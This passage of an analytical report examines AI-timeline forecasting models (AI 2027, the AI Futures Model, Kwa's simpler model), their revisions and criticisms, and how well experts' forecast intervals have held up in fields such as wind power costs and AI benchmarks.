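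The mean total is 16 months in every row, but the median falls as the correlation rises. Assuming a higher correlation therefore makes the forecast more uncertain and also moves the median date earlier. The correlation of 0.7 is itself a judgement, and Lifland and Jurkovic give no source for it.

### Insiders and outside forecasters

The table compares Lifland's and Jurkovic's medians for the gaps with those of the outside forecasters at FutureSearch, in months of progress at the 2024 pace:

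| Gap | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching month-long tasks | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Large codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Working without outside feedback | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Interacting projects | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Specialised skills | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Cost and speed | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything else | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
| Sum of the medians | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |
| Median date of a superhuman coder | 2028 | 2027 | 2032 |

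FutureSearch expected AI to reach month-long tasks sooner than Lifland and Jurkovic did, but its date is later because it thought nearly everything after that would be harder. It used the same interval as Lifland for RE-Bench, so its estimates for the later gaps probably explain most of the four years between their dates. Jurkovic's date is earlier than Lifland's partly because he expected AI to match the best humans on RE-Bench about ten months sooner.

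FutureSearch called it aggressive to assume that AI would need only about four months to cope with codebases ten times as large, because there was little data and the AI might have to understand a million lines to make the necessary changes. Its reasons for the last gap are harder to assess, because the published text repeats its reasoning on feedback word for word. This may be a copying error, but if the forecasters had the same difficulty in mind in both cases, they counted it twice.

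In December 2025, Lifland and Jurkovic corrected Lifland's estimate for cost and speed, noting that he should have reasoned about speed and the number of copies instead. The corrected calculation would have given 1.9 years from one set of data and 0.7 years from another. Their geometric mean is about 14 months, which is twice his original estimate and almost exactly the same as FutureSearch's.

### A trend that reaches infinity

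The outcome also depends on whether time horizons keep doubling at a steady pace. Lifland gave a 45% probability to steady doubling, 45% to a trend in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, and 10% to one in which each takes 10% more. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, an AI safety podcast interview, he said he gave the first two similar weight because he thought the trend should accelerate, but he wasn't sure the data supported that, and other people disagreed.

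If the first doubling takes T months and each later one takes 10% less, n doublings take:

T × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1

The result never exceeds 10T, however large n is, so with a first doubling of 4.7 months, the time horizon becomes infinite within 47 months. The table shows how long the trend takes to reach a required horizon, before any speed-up from AI research. Jurkovic thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of 1.5 months of work, and Lifland thought it would need 10 years of work.

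| Horizon today | Horizon required | Accelerating trend | Steady trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 1.5 months | 31 months | 47 months |
| 15 minutes | 10 years | 39 months | 77 months |
| 15 nanoseconds | 10 years | 47 months | 247 months |

The last row comes from a test by readers of the forecast. One of them, Peter Johnson, complained that the output barely responded to what AI could already do. With a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds, the model's most likely date was still mid-2026 and its median was 2035. Lifland replied that a median of 2035 was very different from one of 2027. He later agreed that the model's behaviour at such low horizons was probably wrong, because he would have thought an accelerating trend much less likely if AI were that weak. The starting horizon strongly affects the steady runs but has little effect on the accelerating runs, which supply most of the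 early dates.

titotal attacked the curve itself. Lifland and Jurkovic had not justified the figure of 10%, and they had entered it without any uncertainty. A different curve with the same number of adjustable values fitted past time horizons about equally well, yet gave a horizon of only a few months in 2030, by which time theirs would have passed infinity. titotal also pointed out that even the "steady" runs accelerate, because the speed-up of AI research applies to them too.

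The authors conceded several points and paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes:

- They had argued that companies were releasing models sooner after training them, and that this supported an accelerating trend. titotal showed that it implied slower growth, and they withdrew the argument.
- A graph they had publicised as the forecast's prediction did not come from the model. It used doublings that shrink by 15%, and it was not typical of the simulated runs.
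- They had fitted a curve to past RE-Bench scores, but the simulation used their own intervals for that date. Lifland defended adjusting the fit by judgement and agreed that the text should have made this clearer.

Lifland and his colleague Daniel Kokotajlo called the model the "least bad" one available and still considered a superhuman coder by 2027 a serious possibility. titotal wanted evidence before anyone modelled an accelerating trend, but leaving the trend out gives it a probability of zero, which is also a judgement. The better complaint is that the authors entered a single number, 10%, when they could have entered a range.

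The accelerating and steady runs overlap too much for wider input intervals to produce an earlier median, as another commenter argued they would. The argument assumes that the accelerating runs, which make up 45% of the total, all finish first. The overall median would then be one of the fastest steady runs, and wider inputs make those faster still. With Lifland's requirement of 10 years, only the doubling time varying, and no research speed-up, the median is about 60 months for the published interval of 2.5 to 9 months and about 61 for a much wider one of 1.5 to 15.

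### What the May 2025 revision changed

Lifland revised both methods in May 2025 and credited Johnson with suggesting or inspiring all of the changes. The median moved from August 2027 to February 2029 with the simpler method, and from December 2028 to March 2030 with benchmarks and gaps. Lifland and Jurkovic list how far each change moved it:

| Change | Simpler method | Benchmarks and gaps |
|---|---|---|
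| Diminishing returns to research | 13 months later | 8 months later |
| Acceleration more likely at longer horizons | 5 later | 1 earlier |
| Uncertainty about software's share of progress | 3 later | 2 later |
| Higher central estimate of that share | 1 earlier | 3 earlier |
| Uncertainty about how fast doublings shrink | 1 later | 1 later |
| New schedule for growth in researchers | none | 4 later |
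| New schedule for growth in computing | none | 2 later |

The effects don't add up exactly because each is estimated from 5,000 random runs and is accurate only to within a month or two. Diminishing returns clearly mattered most. In the April version, if AI permanently doubled the pace of research, software would improve twice as fast for ever. In the revised version, each further gain takes more effort. Adding uncertainty to two previously fixed inputs, including the 10% that titotal criticised, together moved the simpler method's median by only about four months.

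### The successor model

The AI Futures Model replaced both methods in December 2025. It tracks time horizons against effective computing instead of calendar time, so the trend slows when growth in computing or staff slows. Its first milestone is an automated coder, an AI that could replace a company's whole coding staff. This milestone is somewhat easier to reach than a superhuman coder. After that, the model tracks AI's research taste, which is its skill at choosing experiments.

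The inputs come from very different sources. METR's measurements supply the recent trend in time horizons. To estimate how quickly AI gains research taste, AI Futures Project looked at how quickly AI had passed through the human range on various other measures. The survey of 12 people helped it estimate how much taste varies among human researchers. The time horizon that an automated coder needs is mostly a guess, and Kokotajlo wondered whether a horizon of one month would be enough or whether it would have to be 100 years.

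The rate at which doublings get easier is also mostly a judgement. In the AXRP interview, Lifland said he first estimated how much harder some jumps in task length were than others, without looking at what his answers implied for the input. He then chose the value that best matched these estimates, giving a little weight to the fit with past data. This is a good safeguard against working backwards from a preferred date, though the estimate is still one person's. He now gives about a 90% probability to an accelerating trend, twice as much as in April 2025.

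With Lifland's median inputs, the new model dates a superhuman coder to December 2031. The older time-horizon method had given January 2027 on an accelerating trend. AI Futures Project divides the five years between them as follows:

| Reason for the later date | Approximate effect |
|---|---|
| Less benefit from AI research assistance before the milestone | 2 years |
| Experiments now need computing as well as labour | 1 year |
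| Slower projected growth in computing and staff | 1 year |
| New estimates of other inputs, mostly on time horizons | 1 year |

The first two rows are mainly changes to how the model works, and they account for about three of the five years.

### Eight inputs instead of 33

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, thought the AI Futures Model was too complicated and too sensitive to time horizons. Changing one input, the rate at which time-horizon doublings get easier, could move the predicted arrival of an automated coder from 2028 to 2049. Lifland set that input largely by asking himself questions. Kwa suspected that time horizon is too loosely defined for anyone to estimate the rate precisely.

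His alternative, METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, has 8 inputs instead of 33 and makes no use of time horizons. Software efficiency S grows at the rate:

(L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1 − β)

L is human research labour, C is computing and f is the share of research tasks that AI can do. α and ζ determine how much labour and computing contribute, and β determines how quickly further gains become harder. People work only on the tasks AI can't do, so each of those tasks gets 1 / (1 − f) times as much labour. That is twice as much when AI does half the tasks and 100 times as much when it does 99%. The share f rises along an S-shaped curve as effective computing grows, but never reaches 100%.

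The two inputs that matter most are β and v, the steepness of that curve. Effective computing must grow by a factor of e^(4.6/v) to get from half the tasks to 99%. METR gives 1/v a range of 1.5 to 4.2, so the required growth ranges from about 1,000-fold to 240 million-fold. The division between labour and computing matters surprisingly little because both grow quickly.

Kwa's median for 99% automation is 2032, close to the AI Futures Model's date for a superhuman coder. He takes this as a sign that the larger model's conclusions still hold in a simpler one. The agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the models were independent, since he built his model from the larger one and took his inputs partly from other timelines models. He spent only about 15 hours on his model and doesn't put much weight on the exact date.

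He goes further and predicts that any reasonable model will put superhuman AI researchers before 2036, unless progress stalls or someone deliberately slows it. His triangular distributions make that conclusion easier to reach, because they give zero probability to values outside their two endpoints. In METR's test, the median reaches 2036 only when 1/v is above 3.6, and dates after that also require a high β. A forecaster who thought 1/v might be 5, a value the triangle excludes, would probably find later dates more plausible.

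### Which inputs matter

The usual way to find out which inputs most affect a forecast is to change one while holding the others at their central values. Lifland's intervals are 9 to 23 doublings to reach the required time horizon and 2.5 to 9 months per doubling. If the horizon doubles steadily, changing only the number of doublings moves the date from 44 to 110 months away, and changing only the doubling time moves it from 41 to 147 months away.

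The test is easy to run and read, but its result depends on how the other inputs are set. Raising the required horizon from 1.5 months to 10 years delays the forecast date by 30 months on the steady trend but only 8 on the accelerating one. A modeller who ran the test only on the accelerating trend would conclude that the requirement hardly mattered. Kwa partly avoids this problem by drawing the other inputs at random and plotting the median date for each value of the input he is testing.

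A variance-based test changes all the inputs together and asks how much of the spread in the output each one explains. For an input X and an output Y, the share is:

variance of (the average of Y for each value of X) / variance of Y

In the example with steady doublings, the doubling time explains 67% of the variance in the date and the number of doublings explains 26%. The remaining 7% comes from their interaction, because a long doubling time delays the date more when many doublings remain. Changing one input at a time would miss this interaction.

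Both tests use the experts' ranges as given, so an input will look unimportant if the expert was overconfident and made its range too narrow. An input entered as a single number, as the 10% shrinkage was in April 2025, gets a share of exactly zero. Yet on the accelerating trend, with a required horizon of 10 years, the wait is 54 months if each doubling takes 5% less time than the last, 39 months at 10% and 29 months at 15%. The fixed numbers in a model are therefore worth testing as well as the ones with ranges.

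### Updates in 2026

Kokotajlo and Lifland have kept revising their inputs. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo cut his median for the time horizon required of an automated coder from three years to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. The update also shortened the estimated current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 for Kokotajlo and 4.5 for Lifland, after METR published a faster trend and results for new models. Kokotajlo's median date for the arrival of an automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

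The change to the doubling time follows from measurements, while the change to the requirement is an impression of one model and is harder to check. The change to the requirement probably had the smaller effect. Lowering it from three years to one removes 1.6 doublings, which saves about six months if each takes four months, and less if the doublings are getting shorter.

In August 2026 AI Futures Project added two other ways to date the automated coder, one based on AI companies' revenue and one on coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes a company's programmers. The authors prefer uplift, because it is clearer what level of it would amount to full automation. In its simplest form, the method assumes that uplift minus 1 doubles at a steady rate:

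months remaining = doubling time × log₂((uplift required − 1) / (uplift today − 1))

Kokotajlo's median estimates are an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of 5 months and a required uplift of 20, which give a wait of 21 months. Raising the required uplift to 32 adds less than 4 months, so disagreement over that number has little effect on the result. Today's uplift matters much more. If it is 1.04, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly the lowest plausible value, the wait is 44 months. If it is 4, as Anthropic's staff reported in a poll, the wait is 13 months. The forecast date is therefore sensitive to the employee polls that METR considers very weak evidence.

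Kokotajlo got nearly the same answer from time horizons, uplift and revenue, which made him somewhat more confident. He chose his inputs before calculating the dates. But he chose the inputs for all three, and the rest of the model is the same each time, so the three methods' errors are unlikely to be independent. The authors acknowledge that they may have unconsciously leaned towards their existing views.

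### What wide inputs cannot repair

A mistake in a formula affects every run, however widely the inputs vary. The April 2025 code contained one in the step that models the speedup in AI research. The extra speed, the part of the multiplier above 1, was supposed to grow exponentially, but the code applied the growth to the whole multiplier. The table shows the research speed halfway to a superhuman coder, starting from 1.1, for the median and both ends of Lifland's interval.

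| Speed-up once a superhuman coder exists | Halfway, as intended | Halfway, as coded |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| 8.5 | 1.9 | 3.1 |
| 40 | 3.0 | 6.6 |

The coded version is too fast in every row, so drawing from a wider interval would not have cancelled the error. Lifland and Jurkovic disclosed the error in December 2025 and estimated that it had made the median about 9 months too early.

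titotal had already seen the symptom. Running the formula backwards implied that AI progress in 2025 was 66% faster than in 2022, although Jurkovic himself thought AI had sped up algorithmic progress by only 3% to 30%. The intended formula never falls below 1 and would have passed this check. Few parts of these models can be tested against the past, but this one could.

Wide inputs helped the original time-horizon method cover the successor's date of December 2031, which falls well within the method's 80% interval of October 2025 to 2039. But the interval was centred too early by the successor's standards, since the new model gives only a 9% chance of a superhuman coder before the old model's median. The wide range therefore did little to protect a reader who planned around the old median.

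The forecasters adjust the model's output by hand to allow for faults they haven't found. Lifland shifted from late 2030 to mid-2032 mainly for this reason, and he also moved his 90th percentile from 2062 to 2085. His experience supports this practice. In April 2025 he chose 2030 over a model date of 2028, and he later thought 2030 looked closer to right. Kokotajlo kept his median at first and widened the range on both sides. Brendan Halstead, who joined the forecast in August 2026, cut the model's 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 to 60%.

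These adjustments are also expert judgements, and no simulation checks them. More data won't necessarily reduce them. When a reader asked whether another year of evidence should narrow the forecast, AI Futures Project replied that it should on average. But if progress is slower than expected, the range could widen, because the remaining probability would spread over later years in which computing and staff grow more slowly.

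## How well experts' intervals have held up

Experts have forecast wind power costs, training budgets and test scores that were later measured. Comparing those forecasts with the results shows how far to trust an expert's range before it goes into a model, which is useful because nobody can yet check the dates in *AI 2027* or its successor model.

### Scoring an interval

The simplest score is the hit rate, the share of true values that fall inside the intervals. Someone who gives 80% intervals should catch about eight true values in ten. With only ten questions, luck matters a lot, and a perfectly calibrated expert would catch six or fewer about 12% of the time.

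An expert can also game the hit rate. Eight absurdly wide intervals and two absurdly narrow ones will score 80% and tell the modeller nothing. A proper score removes the incentive, because experts can expect their best result only by reporting what they believe. For an interval from l to u that should contain the true value with probability 1 − α, the usual choice is the interval score:

score = (u − l) + (2/α) × (distance by which the true value misses the interval)

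Lower scores are better. For an 80% interval, α is 0.2, so each unit of a miss adds as much to the score as ten units of width. Raising the upper bound by one unit adds 1 to the score for width, but reduces the penalty for a miss by 10 if the true value is higher still. This lowers the expected score only while the chance of a higher value exceeds 10%, so an expert who wants the lowest expected score sets the upper bound at their 90th percentile.

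Morgan's colleague, whose 80% interval for the drive to the airport ran from about 34 to 53 minutes, can compete with a bolder and a more timid driver:

| Interval (minutes) | Drive takes 44 | Drive takes 50 | Drive takes 60 | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 to 46 | 6 | 46 | 146 | 66 |
| 34 to 53 | 19 | 19 | 89 | 42 |
| 10 to 120 | 110 | 110 | 110 | 110 |

A forecaster who gives very wide intervals can have a perfect hit rate and still get the worst score, because the score penalizes width. For quantities that span several factors of ten, it makes sense to score the logarithms, since otherwise a miss on one very large number would dominate the total.

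### Test questions from the experts' own fields

The published studies that use Cooke's classical model show that experts are often overconfident. About three quarters of the experts in these studies had calibration scores below 0.05. With ten test questions, an expert would score that low if their 90% intervals missed about five of the true answers, with the misses spread evenly above and below. Four misses would be enough if they all fell on the same side.

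A hit rate of 50% is therefore a fairly generous guess for the typical expert's 90% intervals. It is only a guess, because the score also penalizes medians that are consistently too high or too low, and some experts may have failed for that reason instead.

Technology forecasts show the same tendency. Savage, Davis and colleagues (2021), in *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts*, note that reviews of past forecasts often find experts seriously overconfident about future cost and performance. How experts are interviewed also seems to matter. Nemet, Diaz Anadon and Verdolini, in *Quantifying the effects of expert selection and elicitation design on experts’ confidence*, compared 16 energy elicitations involving 169 experts and found that experts gave wider ranges when interviewed in person. Wider ranges probably help when experts' ranges are usually too narrow, though they aren't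 automatically better.

### Wind power costs after five years

In 2015 researchers asked wind experts what electricity from a typical new wind project would cost in future years. Each expert gave a median and an 80% interval, with a 10% chance that the actual cost would fall below the interval and a 10% chance that it would fall above. Wiser, Rand and colleagues (2021), in *Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs*, compared these answers with actual costs.

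From 2014 to 2019 the cost of onshore wind power fell by 28% to 36%, depending on the source. The median expert had not expected such a large fall even in the low-cost case, so after only five years the true cost was outside the typical 80% interval. Offshore costs fell by 28% to 49%, also far more than the experts had predicted.

The experts correctly named larger turbines as the most important cause of lower costs, but they underestimated how quickly turbines would grow. By 2019, turbine capacity had already risen by 44% to 48% of the increase they expected by 2030, in less than a third of the time. Developers also had to compete for contracts in auctions, which probably pushed prices down faster than the experts foresaw. The experts were told to ignore changes in interest rates and the price of materials such as steel, both of which fell. Wiser and colleagues estimate that allowing for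 these falls would close only a small part of the gap between forecast and actual costs, perhaps 5% of the cost of onshore power.

Extending the old trend would have done no better. Wright's law, a common rule for such trends, relates a technology's cost to the total amount Q that manufacturers have ever produced:

cost = a × Q^(−b)

The learning rate is the share by which cost falls with each doubling of Q, 1 − 2^(−b). For onshore wind, it was 35% to 46% between 2014 and 2019, two to four times the long-term average. For offshore wind, some studies had found rising costs from 2000 to 2014, so extending the trend would have predicted further increases, whereas the experts at least foresaw that costs would start to fall.

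The more accurate experts had generally been more optimistic about costs and had left a wider gap between their low and median estimates. For onshore wind, they also tended to know several regions and the whole system rather than one component. The finding on optimism is partly hindsight, since any optimist would have looked accurate over those five years.

Wiser and colleagues repeated the survey in 2020 with 140 experts. The 2015 survey had supplied a default starting cost that respondents could leave unchanged. To avoid anchoring, the new one required experts to enter their own. They now expected costs to fall by a further 37% to 49% by 2050, to about half the level predicted in 2015. Because the first survey missed, the researchers warn that the new ranges may also be too narrow.

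### Experts against trend models

Jing Meng and three colleagues made a broader comparison in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (2021). They studied six energy technologies that had probabilistic expert forecasts and for which they could find actual costs. They then used four models to project costs to 2019 from various earlier dates, using only the data available by each date. Some models used Wright's law, and others used a generalised Moore's law, in which costs fall by a steady percentage each year.

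The models' ranges contained the true cost much more often than the experts' ranges did. CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, a summary from the institute of one of the researchers, adds that these were 90% ranges and that the models' medians were closer to the true cost for five of the six technologies. But for five of the six technologies, both the experts' and the models' medians for 2019 were higher than the observed costs.

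This result seems at odds with the wind survey, where trend lines did no better than experts. The width of the forecast ranges probably explains part of the difference. Wiser and colleagues compared central forecasts for one technology during an unusual five years, whereas Meng and colleagues also counted how often the true value fell inside a range. They found that experts' ranges for 2030 are generally narrower than the models'. A wider range can contain the true value even when the central forecast is wrong.

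There is other evidence that simple trends forecast technology reasonably well. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested six rules on the cost histories of 62 technologies by predicting later costs from earlier ones, and Wright's law predicted best. This approach doesn't work for new technologies, though, because they have no history to extrapolate. Meng and colleagues don't claim that models will usually forecast better than experts, because they had only six technologies, looked no more than ten years ahead and studied a period in which policy and markets transformed the whole energy sector.

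A newer method relies on questions that experts can answer more easily. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes how Sievert and colleagues (2024) had experts rate how complex a technology's parts are and how much each project needs them customised. The researchers then used the record of comparable technologies to turn those ratings into learning rates. For onshore wind, solar panels and concentrated solar power, the projected cost ranges overlapped 83% to 100% with actual costs. Overlap is a weak test, since a very wide range will overlap with almost anything, but the approach has the appeal of an easier question, as does asking how many tokens a judge reads instead of asking for Epoch's slowdown factor.

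### Computing prices and training budgets

The superforecasters in the XPT, the 2022 tournament on long-range risks, forecast several inputs to AI timeline models. Hadshar, in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, compared their answers with those of Ajeya Cotra, whose 2020 forecast relied on biological quantities, and with Epoch AI's estimates of the real values. The table gives the superforecasters' answers:

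| Input | Median | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Computing per dollar, end of 2024 | 7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP | 3.6 × 10¹⁷ to 1.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP |
| Cost of the largest training run, end of 2024 | $35 million | $10 million to $70 million |
| Time for better algorithms to halve the computing needed, 2024 to 2030 | 1.6 years | 1.5 to 3.4 years |

Hadshar built the ranges from the group's median 5th and 95th percentiles, so they show a typical superforecaster's uncertainty but leave out most of the disagreement within the group. Only 31 or 32 people answered each question.

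By 2023 the amount of computing per dollar was already above the range, according to the estimate Hadshar used. But the result depends on the choice of estimate and price. Epoch's Direct Approach model started 2023 at 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, which is inside the range. The tournament also asked about a chip's retail price at release, while Cotra allowed for the discounts that large companies get, which she put at a factor of two to three. Some of the error was still avoidable, because a few participants had looked up outdated prices and so unknowingly predicted that computing would cost more in future than it already did.

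The forecast for training costs failed more clearly. Hadshar considered the median of $35 million already wrong in 2023, with more than a year to go. The largest run of 2023 cost about $61 million by Epoch's model, which was still just inside the range. A question on the forecasting site Metaculus, *Most expensive AI training run by year*, later resolved at $178 million for the earliest year on its list. That is two and a half times the superforecasters' upper bound, though the question's year and definition of cost may not match the tournament's exactly. Metaculus users did considerably better, with a median of $128 million and the middle half of their combined forecast running from $60 million to $214 million.

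Many superforecasters had estimated the cost of the largest training run at the time and multiplied it by a modest factor. Cotra made the opposite error in 2020, when she forecast a $1 billion run by 2025. By 2022, she thought this was less likely.

Nobody can score the forecast for algorithms until 2030. The predicted progress looks slow compared with Epoch's historical estimate of a halving every 0.75 years, but progress could still slow down.

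With the superforecasters' medians for these inputs, Cotra's model gave about a 20% chance that someone could afford to train transformative AI by 2050, compared with 46% with her own. The largest part of the difference came from the forecast of spending growth after 2024, which has not yet resolved. An early miss on the starting level gives readers less reason to trust the growth forecast, though it doesn't prove that forecast wrong.

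### Four surprises on AI benchmarks

By 2025 the organisers knew the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists four questions about AI benchmarks, with the average probability each group gave to the actual outcome. MATH consists of competition problems, MMLU of exam questions in many subjects, and QuALITY of questions about long texts.

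| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Best score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Best score on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If the four outcomes were independent, the chance of all four happening would be about 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters' probabilities and about 1 in 500 by the domain experts'. But language models improved faster than most participants expected, and that one development raised every score, so the four misses count for much less than four independent ones would.

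An earlier warning came from a contest on benchmark scores that Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, ran from 2021 to 2023. According to Sarma and colleagues, both AI experts and superforecasters underestimated progress, and the true score on MATH fell far out in the upper tail of their distributions. Steinhardt's own forecasts and those of the Metaculus crowd were the best calibrated. Feedback evidently helped some forecasters more than others. By the second year, machine-learning researchers had improved, while superforecasters at the company Hypermind still predicted scores that were too low.

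Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and domain experts were about equally accurate. Both groups easily beat members of the public, but as individuals they failed to beat two crude rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. The participants' median forecast was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but there was only weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule and none that it beat the trend rule.

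### The 2025 AI Digest survey

A more recent test used people who already expected fast progress. AI Digest, a website that explains AI trends, recruited 421 forecasters around the start of 2025, mainly through its newsletter and social media. Epoch AI analysed the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project. Half of the respondents thought machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Most had some experience in AI, but few had more than five years.

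| Question for the end of 2025 | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks; human experts' baseline is 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
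| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The median forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exactly right. However, the RE-Bench result comes from one model, Gemini 3 Pro, on five of the seven tasks, and another model might have scored higher. The OSWorld forecast looked good when the outcome was recorded as 66.3%, but Epoch AI raised that figure to 72.6% after the analysis appeared, which doubled the error.

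Respondents' forecasts missed by more on Cybench than on any other benchmark. Some respondents cited the difficulty of the tasks but did not extrapolate the recent trend. Others expected companies not to publish high scores, because a model that wins hacking contests attracts scrutiny.

The revenue forecast was too low by almost half, and correcting the survey's outdated baseline would have removed only a small part of the error. The survey gave respondents a figure from August 2024, but the revenue rate at the end of that year was closer to $6.4 billion. Many respondents reasoned that revenue would double or triple. Even tripling the correct figure gives only $19.2 billion, and revenue actually grew about 4.8-fold.

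The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its official risk ratings for its models. The median respondent gave a 60% chance for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and all three ratings rose. (OpenAI dropped a fourth category, persuasion.) These forecasts have a Brier score (the average squared difference between a probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0) of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% each time. The weapons question accounted for most of the error. Many respondents doubted that a model could invent new threats, but they underestimated how much one could help people with only basic training, which was enough for the higher rating.

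Epoch AI compared medians with outcomes, so these results show which way the forecasts erred but not how often intervals contained the outcome. The outcome was above the forecasters' median on five of the seven numerical questions, and these forecasters were more optimistic about AI than almost anyone else.

### Forecasts that ran ahead of events

Experts sometimes overestimate technological progress, as they did on the tournament's climate questions. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and domain experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. For carbon dioxide captured directly from the air, the superforecasters' median forecast was 320,000 tonnes a year and the domain experts' was 600,000, about 60 times the actual figure of roughly 10,000. The domain experts were further off than the superforecasters on both questions, although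 they had been closer on AI.

The AI Digest respondents also overestimated two outcomes. They expected about three times as much public concern about technology as pollsters found. Their median forecast for a single model's score on SWE-bench Verified was 88%, but all the models Epoch AI had run could together solve only 87% of its problems.

*AI 2027* also gave dates that its authors later judged too early. Their successor model put a superhuman coder years later, although they brought some dates forward again in early 2026. These revisions are still forecasts, and the actual date is unknown. The AI Digest survey offers a small, indirect check, because some respondents held a view of AI progress close to the scenario's. Those who expected machines to outdo people at every task by 2030 tended to predict higher benchmark scores than the others. They were slightly less accurate, but the difference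 was too small to rule out chance.

### What near-term scores can show about long-range inputs

Sarma and colleagues recommend frequent tournaments on questions that resolve within 6 to 24 months, partly to learn whose long-range forecasts deserve more weight. Such tournaments can score forecasts of several inputs to timeline models, including training costs, chip prices and the pace of algorithmic progress, but not estimates of the length of text an AI must be able to sustain to transform the economy, because no outcome will settle that within two years.

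Forecasters' accuracy on short-run questions may be little help in judging their long-run forecasts. In the XPT, participants' short-run accuracy had almost no correlation with their views on the risks humanity faces by 2100. Forecasters can also agree about next year's benchmark scores and still disagree about what the scores mean. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil, co-founder of the AI company Mechanize. Erdil expects advanced AI to take decades, mainly because he considers benchmarks a poorer guide to real ability than Lifland does.

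For the same reason, the low forecasts for benchmarks don't show that Epoch's staff set K-performance too high. If AI systems pass a test earlier than expected, they may be more capable than people thought, or the test may require less capability. RE-Bench tasks, for example, give quick feedback and involve little of the parallel work and large codebases of real AI research. The revenue figures are some evidence for the first explanation, since customers don't pay for benchmark scores.

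Once 2026 is over, anyone can score the time-horizon forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute's spring survey. METR's staff did fairly well on a similar question, but they were forecasting their own organisation's measurements. The XPT's question on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say that artificial general intelligence exists resolves in 2030. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts 9%. This outcome is closer to the main question than any benchmark, although it will still be a single observation.

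### Widening every interval by a fixed factor

If experts' ranges are too narrow, a modeller can stretch all of them by the same factor. For bell-shaped errors centred on the expert's median, the factor follows from the hit rate:

factor = z for the stated confidence / z for the observed hit rate

Here z is the same quantity as in the formulas for fitting a curve to an interval. If 90% intervals contain only 50% of true values, as a generous reading of Cooke's studies suggests, the factor is 1.645 / 0.674, or 2.44.

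Applying this remedy on a logarithmic scale widens the superforecasters' range for training costs from $10 million to $70 million to a range of $1.6 million to $190 million, which barely includes the $178 million from Metaculus. The interval score, measured in factors of ten, improves from 9.0 to 2.1, so the remedy works on this question. But the range did not need to extend downward, because Cotra had guessed in 2020 that somebody had already spent $2 million to $8 million on one run, and the largest run was never likely to get cheaper.

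Multiplying both original bounds by three would have given an interval of $30 million to $210 million and a score of 0.85, but nobody knew the right multiplier in 2022. Routinely assuming faster progress would have improved the forecasts for wind power and benchmarks but worsened those for hydrogen and carbon capture.

A modeller can't tell from the hit rate alone whether to shift experts' intervals or widen them. An 80% interval of the correct width contains only about half of true values if its centre is always too low by half that width, and a correctly centred interval that is much too narrow can have the same hit rate. The modeller also has to look at the direction of the misses, though misses in a single field may all reflect one surprise.

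A widening factor estimated from a small sample is unreliable. If an expert's 90% intervals contain five of ten true values, the expert's long-run hit rate could plausibly be anything from 19% to 81%, which corresponds to widening factors from about 7 down to 1.2. Even these ranges assume that the ten questions are independent.

A factor of 2.44 would widen Epoch's 80% interval for K-performance from 2,000–222,000 tokens to a range from 67 tokens (about 50 words) to 6.7 million. The corresponding range for computing would grow from 13 orders of magnitude to 32, with the slowdown factor held fixed. Liu estimates that GPT-4 could already pass for human for about 170 tokens, so the widened K-performance interval includes requirements that AI had met by 2023 without having a transformative effect.
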